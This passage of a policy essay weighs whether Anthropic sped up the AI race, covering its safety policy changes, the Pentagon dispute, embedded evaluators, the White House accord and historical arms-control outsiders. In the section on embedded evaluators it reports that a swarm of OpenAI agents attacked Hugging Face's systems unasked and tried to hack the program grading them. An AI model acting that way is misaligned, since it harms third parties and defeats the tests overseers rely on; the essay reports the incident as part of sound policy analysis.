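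*The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026 ahead of Anthropic's public share sale, is much shorter and angrier. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while it "races to build it first," and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company." More than ninety people signed it, including the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the physicist Max Tegmark and three winners of the Fields Medal.

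The statement's signatories have different aims. They include Beff Jezos, the pen name of Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to develop faster (Constantin, *‘Not a safe AI company’*, 2026). Others campaign to pause AI, and a few have businesses or products that compete with Anthropic's, such as Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, says in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it "joined" the coalition, although the statement gives the centre's own contact address. Such a broad alliance shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but it adds no evidence about whether Anthropic has sped up the race, because the statement is one paragraph of accusations without supporting facts. The charge of racing fits Anthropic's conduct, but it fits OpenAI and Google just as well. The signatories single out Anthropic because it claims to be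 different.

Nate Soares, who signed it and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a more careful version of the charge the next day in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He does not claim to know whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you could do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" that made it seem necessary. By this standard, a careful company that wins customers and publishes good research could still fail if it does not try hard enough to end the race.

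### Amodei's answer

Amodei gave his fullest defence in October 2026, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin had listed nine reasons for doubting the company, four of them about speed: Anthropic was designing its own chips, had agreed to $500 billion in deals for computing power, was spending heavily on using AI to speed up its research, and had let Claude lead a quarter of its development work. The others were about weaker safety rules, a draft bill, and public statements that Calvin thought misleading or reckless.

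Amodei took responsibility for some mistakes in the last group and defended the changes to the rules as necessary flexibility. He called the four items about speed ordinary business that predated his call to pace the frontier. That timing may mean he was not hypocritical, but it does not rebut the charge that Anthropic sped up the race, because chips ordered before the essay will train models just as quickly as chips ordered after it.

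He then offered his own list of nine choices from the past year that had cost Anthropic money or political goodwill. As Mowshowitz summarises it, the company had

- supported SB 53, a California law on AI safety
- put very strict biological safeguards on its models
- delayed Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability
- published an essay on AI policy
- clashed with the Department of War
- supported controls on exporting chips
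- refused to sell to companies based in China
- published long reports on its models
- given 5 percent of its stock to a fund for public benefit.

Mowshowitz accepts that these were expensive and does not think any was a cynical scheme, but he suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic's decision in several cases.

The list is good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for its principles, but most of it doesn't answer the charge that the company is speeding up AI. Biological safeguards make a model less dangerous but don't delay the next one. The export controls and the refusal to sell in China may slow Chinese companies, but they don't slow the race among American ones. Only the delay of Mythos held back Anthropic's own frontier AI. Since then the company has gone further by delaying its next large training run. Amodei wrote in November that it had at many points given up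 revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had an equally good tool. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* counts this as a two-month delay. Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, reports that Amodei puts the delay at four months, presumably because he counts from when the company first had the model.

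Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June and found that the danger was at least partly real. The model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, although its advantage in finding them was less clear. Some cynics think the warnings about Mythos were a way of advertising it, and Stratechery has some sympathy for that view. But withholding it for even two months was a commercial risk, because OpenAI and Google were close behind.

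But the delay did more to prevent misuse than to slow the race. Anthropic's researchers could keep using the model while the public waited, so it could still help them build its successor. Every competitor also learned from the announcement that such a model was possible, much as Soviet physicists had learned from Hiroshima that a bomb would work. And the model was a large step forward. It arrived seven months early, and Anthropic kept it from the public for two to four months, less time than it had gained.

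### Whether rivals would have got there anyway

The best remaining defence is that Anthropic is replaceable. OpenAI matched its record within days, so if Anthropic had never existed, the best public model in mid-November 2026 would have been about as capable. Some of Anthropic's researchers would have gone on building models at OpenAI, and Google would have had more money and chips for its own models. A few of Anthropic's investors might have backed a start-up that cared less about safety.

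This defence is plausible for any one release but weaker for the whole six years. It assumes that OpenAI would have progressed just as fast without Anthropic, but OpenAI has spent those years competing with Anthropic for customers and staff, and might have released GPT-6.2 Astra later if Fable 5.2 had not been about to appear. The defence also proves less than it seems to, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each truthfully say that the other two would have caught up within weeks, and a race between three can still be faster than a race between two, as the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues implies.

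The defence also conflicts with the rest of Amodei's argument. If Anthropic's lead is so small that its absence would hardly have delayed anyone, it has little time for caution at the critical moment, and nearly all the benefit of its entry has to come from making its rivals safer. If its lead is larger, it has probably also accelerated the field more.

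## Whether Anthropic's safety practices spread to its rivals

If Anthropic has made its rivals safer, the clearest evidence should be in their frontier safety policies, the published rules on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what safeguards each one triggers. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and most of its large American competitors have since published their own.

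### From one policy to twelve

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023 and thanked METR, then called ARC Evals, for its help. METR had worked out much of the idea, which was that a company would name in advance the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, test for them, and stop if it found one before the matching safeguards were ready. METR published its own account of the concept a week later. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

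Later that May, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, signed a set of commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. They promised to publish policies of this kind before the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

METR counted twelve published policies in 2025, ten of them from the original Seoul signatories. In early 2026, Williams and Freund still counted twelve companies with such policies, including Anthropic, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. None of the twelve is Chinese, so the practice has not reached the competitors that American developers cite most often as a reason to hurry.

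### What the rivals copied

The other companies copied the basic structure. Their policies set thresholds for capabilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, and describe tests and safeguards.

The three leading companies also acted on their policies. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help a novice make a biological weapon. In July OpenAI applied stricter biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent for a similar reason. In August Google reported that a version of Gemini had reached an early-warning level for the same danger. These events are consistent with a race to the top, but also with three companies that had similar policies building similarly capable models at about the same time. OpenAI had said in advance that it expected to cross its threshold.

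Companies were less willing to copy the promise to stop. The first version of OpenAI's policy came close, since it ruled out further development of any model that still posed a "critical" risk after safeguards. Meta's 2025 policy reserved its strictest response for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model no more dangerous than its competitors could avoid that response. xAI aimed for a model that lied less than half the time on a test of honesty.

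Escape clauses spread more readily. Anthropic's original policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Williams and Freund point out that the second version, from October 2024, also allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. That April OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's example may have helped such clauses spread, but it may not have been their source, because METR had also suggested wording for them.

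### What made them publish

Amodei attributes much of Anthropic's influence to hiring pressure, and says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Anthropic does win recruits from its rivals. SignalFire, an investment firm, calculated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. But nobody has published a case in which a rival adopted a frontier safety policy because it was losing recruits. WhatsApp's technical documents named the Signal protocol, but no comparable evidence shows where the rivals' policies came from.

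Governments played a more visible role. Before the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. In late October it issued a guide to good practice that included "responsible capability scaling", which closely resembled what METR and Anthropic had just described. That same week, OpenAI announced the team that would write its framework. The Seoul commitments then set companies a deadline, and several, including Meta, Amazon and xAI, published a policy or a draft only days before it.

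These explanations partly overlap. Officials could ask for such policies more easily once a leading company had shown that it could write one and still do business. Without Anthropic's example, the British guide might have been vaguer, or companies might have resisted it more. METR could have found another company to go first, but perhaps not as soon. Anthropic probably caused some of the spread by setting an example that governments then expected other companies to follow. Hiring may have helped, but the public record can be explained without it.

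### SB 53 and Anthropic's lobbying

Laws have since made some of this compulsory. Williams and Freund write that the companies' voluntary policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's rules. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. These developers can therefore no longer quietly abandon their frameworks. They can still choose their own thresholds, so the law does more to make them disclose their standards than to raise them.

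Anthropic was the first major AI developer to endorse SB 53, three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had urged him to let companies comply through federal or European arrangements instead, and industry groups opposed the bill. State senator Scott Wiener wrote it, drawing on a report by experts Newsom had appointed after vetoing an earlier bill. Anthropic's support helped by undercutting the claim that no frontier company could accept such a law, but it was only one of several reasons the bill became law.

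The company's record on other bills is more mixed. In 2024 it asked Wiener to weaken the earlier bill, SB 1047, partly by removing the state's power to sue a developer before any harm had occurred. Wiener made many of the changes. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it, and Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic's letters are consistent with both the defenders' view that the company made a bad bill workable and the critics' view that a company which claims to need regulation used its influence to weaken the strongest proposal available.

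The same dispute returned in October 2026, when Politico published a confidential federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not have required outside evaluators to be licensed, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

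Six weeks later Amodei publicly asked for more. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his proposal that government agencies or evaluators they license should test frontier models, and that the government should be able to block both releases and internal training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling," leaving states free to go further. Either the backlash changed Anthropic's position, or the draft was an opening offer that Anthropic thought Congress might pass. Critics will reasonably judge Anthropic by which version its lobbyists now push.

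### Version 3 gives up the promise to pause

Until 2026, Anthropic presented its policy as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards had made the risk acceptable. Version 3 of the policy, published on 24 February 2026, removed this pause commitment. Williams and Freund describe the main changes.

| | Before February 2026 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
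| If required safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | No promise to pause |
| Protection of models from theft by governments | A requirement for more capable models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| How far ahead the policy sets safeguards | Two capability levels | One capability level |
| Next threshold for automated AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | A model that can fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
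| Reporting on risk | Mainly reports on individual models | A report on overall risk every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of nonbinding goals. It also promised to try to match any rival's safeguard that is more effective than its own and costs about the same.

Its main argument was that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does, so if Anthropic stopped while others continued, less careful companies would lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave staff a reason to conclude that a model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring that it had would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

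Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, acknowledged that the biggest change was abandoning the implied promise of a unilateral pause. He thought strong enough regulation was unlikely, and said that no one could yet achieve the best protection against theft by governments. He told critics that he had always expected such policies to work by leading to regulation rather than by making one company stop. His writing from 2024, which recommended escape clauses, supports this. However, he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral judge.

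Many critics had understood the promise differently. Some recalled Anthropic employees telling them explicitly that it was binding, and some said that people had chosen jobs because of it. As with its early assurances about not pushing the frontier, Anthropic had let people believe it had promised more than it later said it had. The Seoul commitments make this harder to excuse as a misunderstanding, because in signing them Anthropic had promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds, with no exception for what competitors did.

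Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would break. They also valued the new risk reports, which cover models that Anthropic uses internally but has not released. But they still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have alarmed governments and the public far more than a report in which Anthropic called the risk too high and explained why it was continuing anyway. They also argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should by its own logic be pushing harder for regulation.

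Version 3 of the policy is a serious problem for the race to the top. Under the old policy, Anthropic committed to strong future safeguards and could weaken them if competitors did not match them. It now commits to weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead. If every company adopted that rule while the leaders were nearly level, none would have to strengthen its safeguards first. Anthropic can still set an example through its reports, but it has largely stopped promising to set one with its most expensive safeguards.

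Williams and Freund feared that others would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Google DeepMind and OpenAI had adopted their escape clauses about a year earlier, so on this point Anthropic was moving towards its rivals. The new threshold for automated research may matter more. Anthropic estimates that Claude was leading a quarter of its research and development by August 2026. At the old threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Version 3 sets a higher threshold, at which it only recommends that the industry make such a case.

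### The Pentagon's ultimatum

In the same week, Anthropic kept a different commitment at great expense. It was supplying Claude to the US Defense Department, including for classified work, but its terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On the day Anthropic published version 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to agree.

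Amodei replied that the company could not "in good conscience" do so. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can also stop military contractors from using a supplier. Anthropic sued, and it won an early ruling in California in March but lost one in Washington in April.

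Anthropic's rivals did not insist on equally firm limits. xAI had already accepted the department's terms for classified work. OpenAI announced an agreement within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it contained the same two limits, but it also allowed the department to use the models for all lawful purposes, so the limits depended heavily on what the law and the department's rules already forbade. In April The Information reported that Google had also agreed to allow use for "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract stated that its AI was not intended for mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no veto over lawful operations.

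The dispute put roughly the kind of pressure on OpenAI that Amodei describes. Hundreds of employees at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and many customers switched to Claude. OpenAI's head of robotics hardware resigned. Within days Altman conceded that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy," and OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentionally using its systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's refusal probably improved OpenAI's contract, but it did not keep frontier AI out of the uses Anthropic objected to, because the department had other suppliers.

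### Embedded evaluators

In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. Then a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face and others without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei wrote in September that a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could do catastrophic damage. He proposed that companies first admit embedded evaluators, then agree on limits with one another and with democratic governments, and that those governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

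An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Evaluators would report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. He regarded embedded evaluators as the key to verifying any later agreement to slow down, and committed Anthropic to accepting them without waiting for anyone else.

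Anthropic's rivals responded quickly when Amodei called for embedded evaluators. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, links to his post on X and to similar posts by Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. According to the times encoded in the posts' ID numbers, Musk posted about an hour after Amodei, Altman after two and a half hours, Hassabis after nine hours, and Nadella the next day. This is the best evidence that Anthropic's example can influence its rivals, but competition for recruits cannot explain it, because companies would not have lost recruits within hours. Public alarm about the Hugging Face attack had made it embarrassing to refuse.

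The practice also had some precedent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

A promise to embed evaluators means little without details. Signatories of the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, asked that evaluators have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees, private conversations with staff, and control over their own publications. They also asked that evaluators have no other significant business with the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

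According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company began giving a METR team employee-like access on 15 October and was also working with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR staff had company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could require them to redact some sensitive findings. Accenture is a questionable choice by the Forum's standard, because in December 2025 it announced a large partnership to help businesses use Claude. METR has shown more independence. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), METR's November assessment of how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own research alarmed people in the field and led to calls for new regulation.

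OpenAI's programme is narrower. The company announced it on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* and chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to take part. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

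Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This makes it harder for employees to report problems that managers would prefer to hide. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

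Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But Apollo can tell the public when OpenAI declines to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction only because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful but still leave the assessors well short of employee-like access.

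### The White House accord

OpenAI presented its programme as fulfilling a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it had signed on 29 September along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing," including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board committee (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding." Nobody announced any means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

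The accord extended outside evaluation to companies that had shown less interest in it, including Nvidia and Meta. But it did not require employee-like access, so OpenAI's promise under the accord was easier to keep than the one Altman had made 17 days earlier. Frontier safety policies had spread in much the same way, with governments bringing in more companies at a lower standard.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the White House published on 3 December. By 31 December each signatory is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors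 have no deadline for finishing their work.

Anthropic cannot take credit for all of this. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing an industry standards body before the September alarm, and that Hassabis's July essay had prompted the talks. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. In this case Anthropic followed Google's lead. A race to the top can work that way too, but it weakens the claim that the industry needs Anthropic in particular to start one.

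### Slowing down without the others

On 30 November Amodei announced two steps that do concern speed. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Lotz reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

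Nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic briefly held back a training run for much the same reasons that would have required a pause under its old policy. This is some evidence that Anthropic will be careful even when no commitment requires it. But the company decided for itself when to pause and for how long, and outsiders learned of the pause only when Amodei chose to tell them.

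Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay may matter a lot for Anthropic's position but do little to slow AI. Lifland, who works on AI forecasting at the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would put off dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. Gan's model roughly equates a month with one or two percentage points of risk, so two or three days would be worth at most a fifth of a point.

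Lifland expected more from the waiting period. He estimated that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimated would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, while a domestic slowdown might gain only a year or two.

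By the first week of December, no rival was publicly known to have matched the delay or the waiting period. OpenAI and Anthropic had published their pretraining losses but had not agreed to a limit. The White House deadlines do not concern speed. Rivals have copied Anthropic's policies and, in part, its evaluators, at some expense and some loss of privacy, but they have not yet copied the measures that would slow them down.

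## What was achieved by people who did not build

METR developed much of the idea behind frontier safety policies without ever building a frontier model. This counts against the third premise of the argument for joining, that people need to be at the frontier to influence a technology. If outsiders can do nearly as well, an entrant adds to the race for little gain. The history of biological weapons is a good test, because an outsider helped persuade one superpower to give them up.

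### Meselson and biological weapons

Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist at Harvard, spent the summer of 1963 as a consultant to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. When he visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland, an officer told him that germs were a cheaper way to kill than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason for the United States not to develop germ weapons. It already had nuclear weapons, which few countries could afford, and would only lose by showing poorer countries how to get similar destructive power cheaply.

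In 1967 Matthew Meselson and his colleagues sent President Johnson a petition from some 5,000 scientists asking for a review of US policy on chemical and biological weapons. Little happened until 1969, when Henry Kissinger, whom Meselson knew from Harvard, became President Nixon's national security adviser. The new administration began a review, and Meselson sent Kissinger papers arguing against biological weapons. Nixon renounced these weapons on 25 November 1969, and the following February he also renounced toxins, which are poisons made by living things. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling both, opened for signature in April 1972.

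Meselson was one of several influences on the decision. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had asked for the review, and many officers doubted that germs were much use in battle. The government also faced criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah after a nerve gas trial. These pressures might have led to cuts without Meselson. His argument does more to explain why Nixon gave up the whole class of weapons, including the option of retaliating in kind, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff had wanted to keep.

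The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built up the largest biological weapons programme in history. *Are you really in a race?* attributes this at least partly to a mistake, since Soviet leaders believed the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed they would cheat. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, has argued that the US government encouraged the mistake by using double agents to tell Moscow that secret American work was continuing. Soviet biologists also had a reason to support the programme, because it brought military money to a field that Stalin's government had crippled.

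In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and for some years Meselson found their explanation plausible. He led a team to the city in 1992 and showed that the anthrax had come from the plant. Like the Soviet leaders, he had misjudged what the other country was doing because he could not inspect it.

Leaving a race does not necessarily slow a rival. The convention did not provide for inspections, and the Soviet government did not believe that the Americans had stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, too, competitors may keep racing if each thinks the other will never stop. But there is little reason to think that the Soviet Union would have done less if the United States had kept its programme. The Soviet government ordered a hydrogen bomb within a month of the Americans going ahead with theirs.

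The United States also risked little by giving up biological weapons, because it could still respond to a biological attack with nuclear weapons. A company that stops building frontier AI has no comparable alternative.

### Pugwash

In 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein published a manifesto that called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later 22 scientists, including Americans and Russians, met in the Canadian village of Pugwash. Joseph Rotblat, who had left Los Alamos, ran the Pugwash conferences for many years. Participants spoke as individuals, so governments could try out ideas without committing themselves, although the Soviet government chose which Soviet scientists could attend.

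Negotiations over a complete ban on nuclear tests were stuck on inspections, which Soviet leaders regarded as spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed "black boxes," sealed instruments that would record tremors in both countries. Khrushchev took up the idea that December and also offered two or three inspections a year, but Kennedy's negotiators wanted more. The 1963 treaty left underground tests legal, so it needed neither the boxes nor the inspections. Pugwash had helped narrow the disagreement over a complete ban, but the two governments never agreed on one.

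Pugwash has a better claim to credit for the 1972 treaty on missile defence. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista traces its influence on the treaty in *Unarmed Forces* (1999). From 1964, American participants tried to convince their Soviet colleagues that defences would only lead the other side to build more missiles. Most of the Soviets at first saw nothing wrong with defending a country, and Premier Alexei Kosygin said much the same to President Johnson in 1967. Some of the Soviet scientists changed their minds and took the argument to their government. The cost and poor performance of the Soviet defences also gave Moscow reason to limit them, so Pugwash probably made the treaty easier to accept without being the main cause.

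Governments listened to many of these people because they had once built weapons. Rotblat and Szilárd had worked on the first atomic bomb and Igor Tamm on the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Jack Ruina, who argued against missile defence at Pugwash in 1964, had run the Pentagon agency that researched it.

Linus Pauling is an important exception. He turned down a post at Los Alamos, yet in 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition against nuclear testing signed by more than 9,000 scientists, and he helped make fear of fallout a political problem for Kennedy and Khrushchev. Pauling already had a Nobel Prize in chemistry, and Meselson was well known for showing how DNA copies itself. Both needed a scientific reputation, but they earned it without building the weapons they opposed.

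### The 2023 letters

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause, which Musk signed and which gathered more than 30,000 signatures. No frontier company announced a pause in response. Governments and companies could have used a pause to work out how to verify a slowdown, which they still could not do in 2026. Amodei objected that models in 2023 were too weak to be worth studying, which is a fair objection if the only use of a pause is to study them.

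In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) notes that the signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. Hinton had left Google that month to speak freely about the dangers. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also signed.

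About a week later the British government announced the first international AI summit, and that autumn it set up an institute to test frontier models. The statement helped make extinction a respectable subject for ministers to discuss. But it does not deserve all the credit, because the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the three chief executives a few days before it came out. It also contained no specific demands, so the executives could sign it and keep building.

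### The summer of 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 were builders, and some ran the companies. Amodei and Kaplan of Anthropic signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed the letter. It was easy to endorse because the signers asked only for the tools to slow down later, and no one was asked to slow down yet. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, added that he wanted the laboratories to start designing these tools without waiting for the government.

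Amodei took the title of his September essay from a phrase in the letter. The letter also called for international work. That autumn the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but there is no public evidence that the letter led to the hotline.

Outside evaluators had a more traceable effect. OpenAI first described its agents' attack on Hugging Face at the end of July. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) says the public did not learn that the incident was much worse than OpenAI had implied until METR published its investigation in August. Amodei's essay links to METR's report and gives the attack as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. METR's findings therefore probably influenced the head of a frontier company, although he would have heard about the attack without them.

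Evaluators can usually report only what a company lets them see, and cannot punish it. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator such as METR can embarrass a company or stop working with it, but cannot fine the company or block a model.

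Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) describes colleagues who feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their company's place if it stops, and they may take part in enormous harm if it continues. Benton thinks that even holding AI progress at its present pace could be a win, and that the technical means of doing so can be built. He thinks political will is missing, as is protection from antitrust law for companies that agree to hold back together. He doubts that the political will can appear while outsiders cannot see what is happening at the frontier, so he wants companies to disclose how fast their capabilities are growing, report near-misses, and submit to independent assessment.

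Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more attention. He had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and, for the last few months, at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He said Anthropic's staff believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon presented this argument for joining the race as part of the problem.

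Coxon's former colleagues did not contradict him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) thinks these replies explain why the posts spread much further than earlier resignations with the same message.

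Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after Coxon resigned, and told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Coxon may have affected the essay's timing or reception, but the employee letter and METR's report came before his resignation, and Amodei had probably been working on the detailed three-step plan for longer than four days. Coxon had suggested that a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, but Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress."

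Politicians reacted quickly but changed little. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack. President Trump called efforts to limit AI a "conspiracy," according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Two weeks later he had six companies sign the White House accord, whose terms Basu summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That summer's warnings probably helped bring about the accord, given how recently Trump had been dismissing the problem, but they did not produce a limit on the speed of AI development.

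### Do outsiders need insiders?

Defenders of entry can reply that these outsiders all had help from insiders. Meselson learned about the weapons as a government consultant and knew Kissinger personally. Evaluators need a company to give them its models and records. The 2023 statement carried more weight because the heads of the leading laboratories had signed it. People believed Coxon partly because he had just left one of the companies and employees there confirmed what he wrote. A movement made up only of outsiders would know less, and officials could dismiss it more easily.

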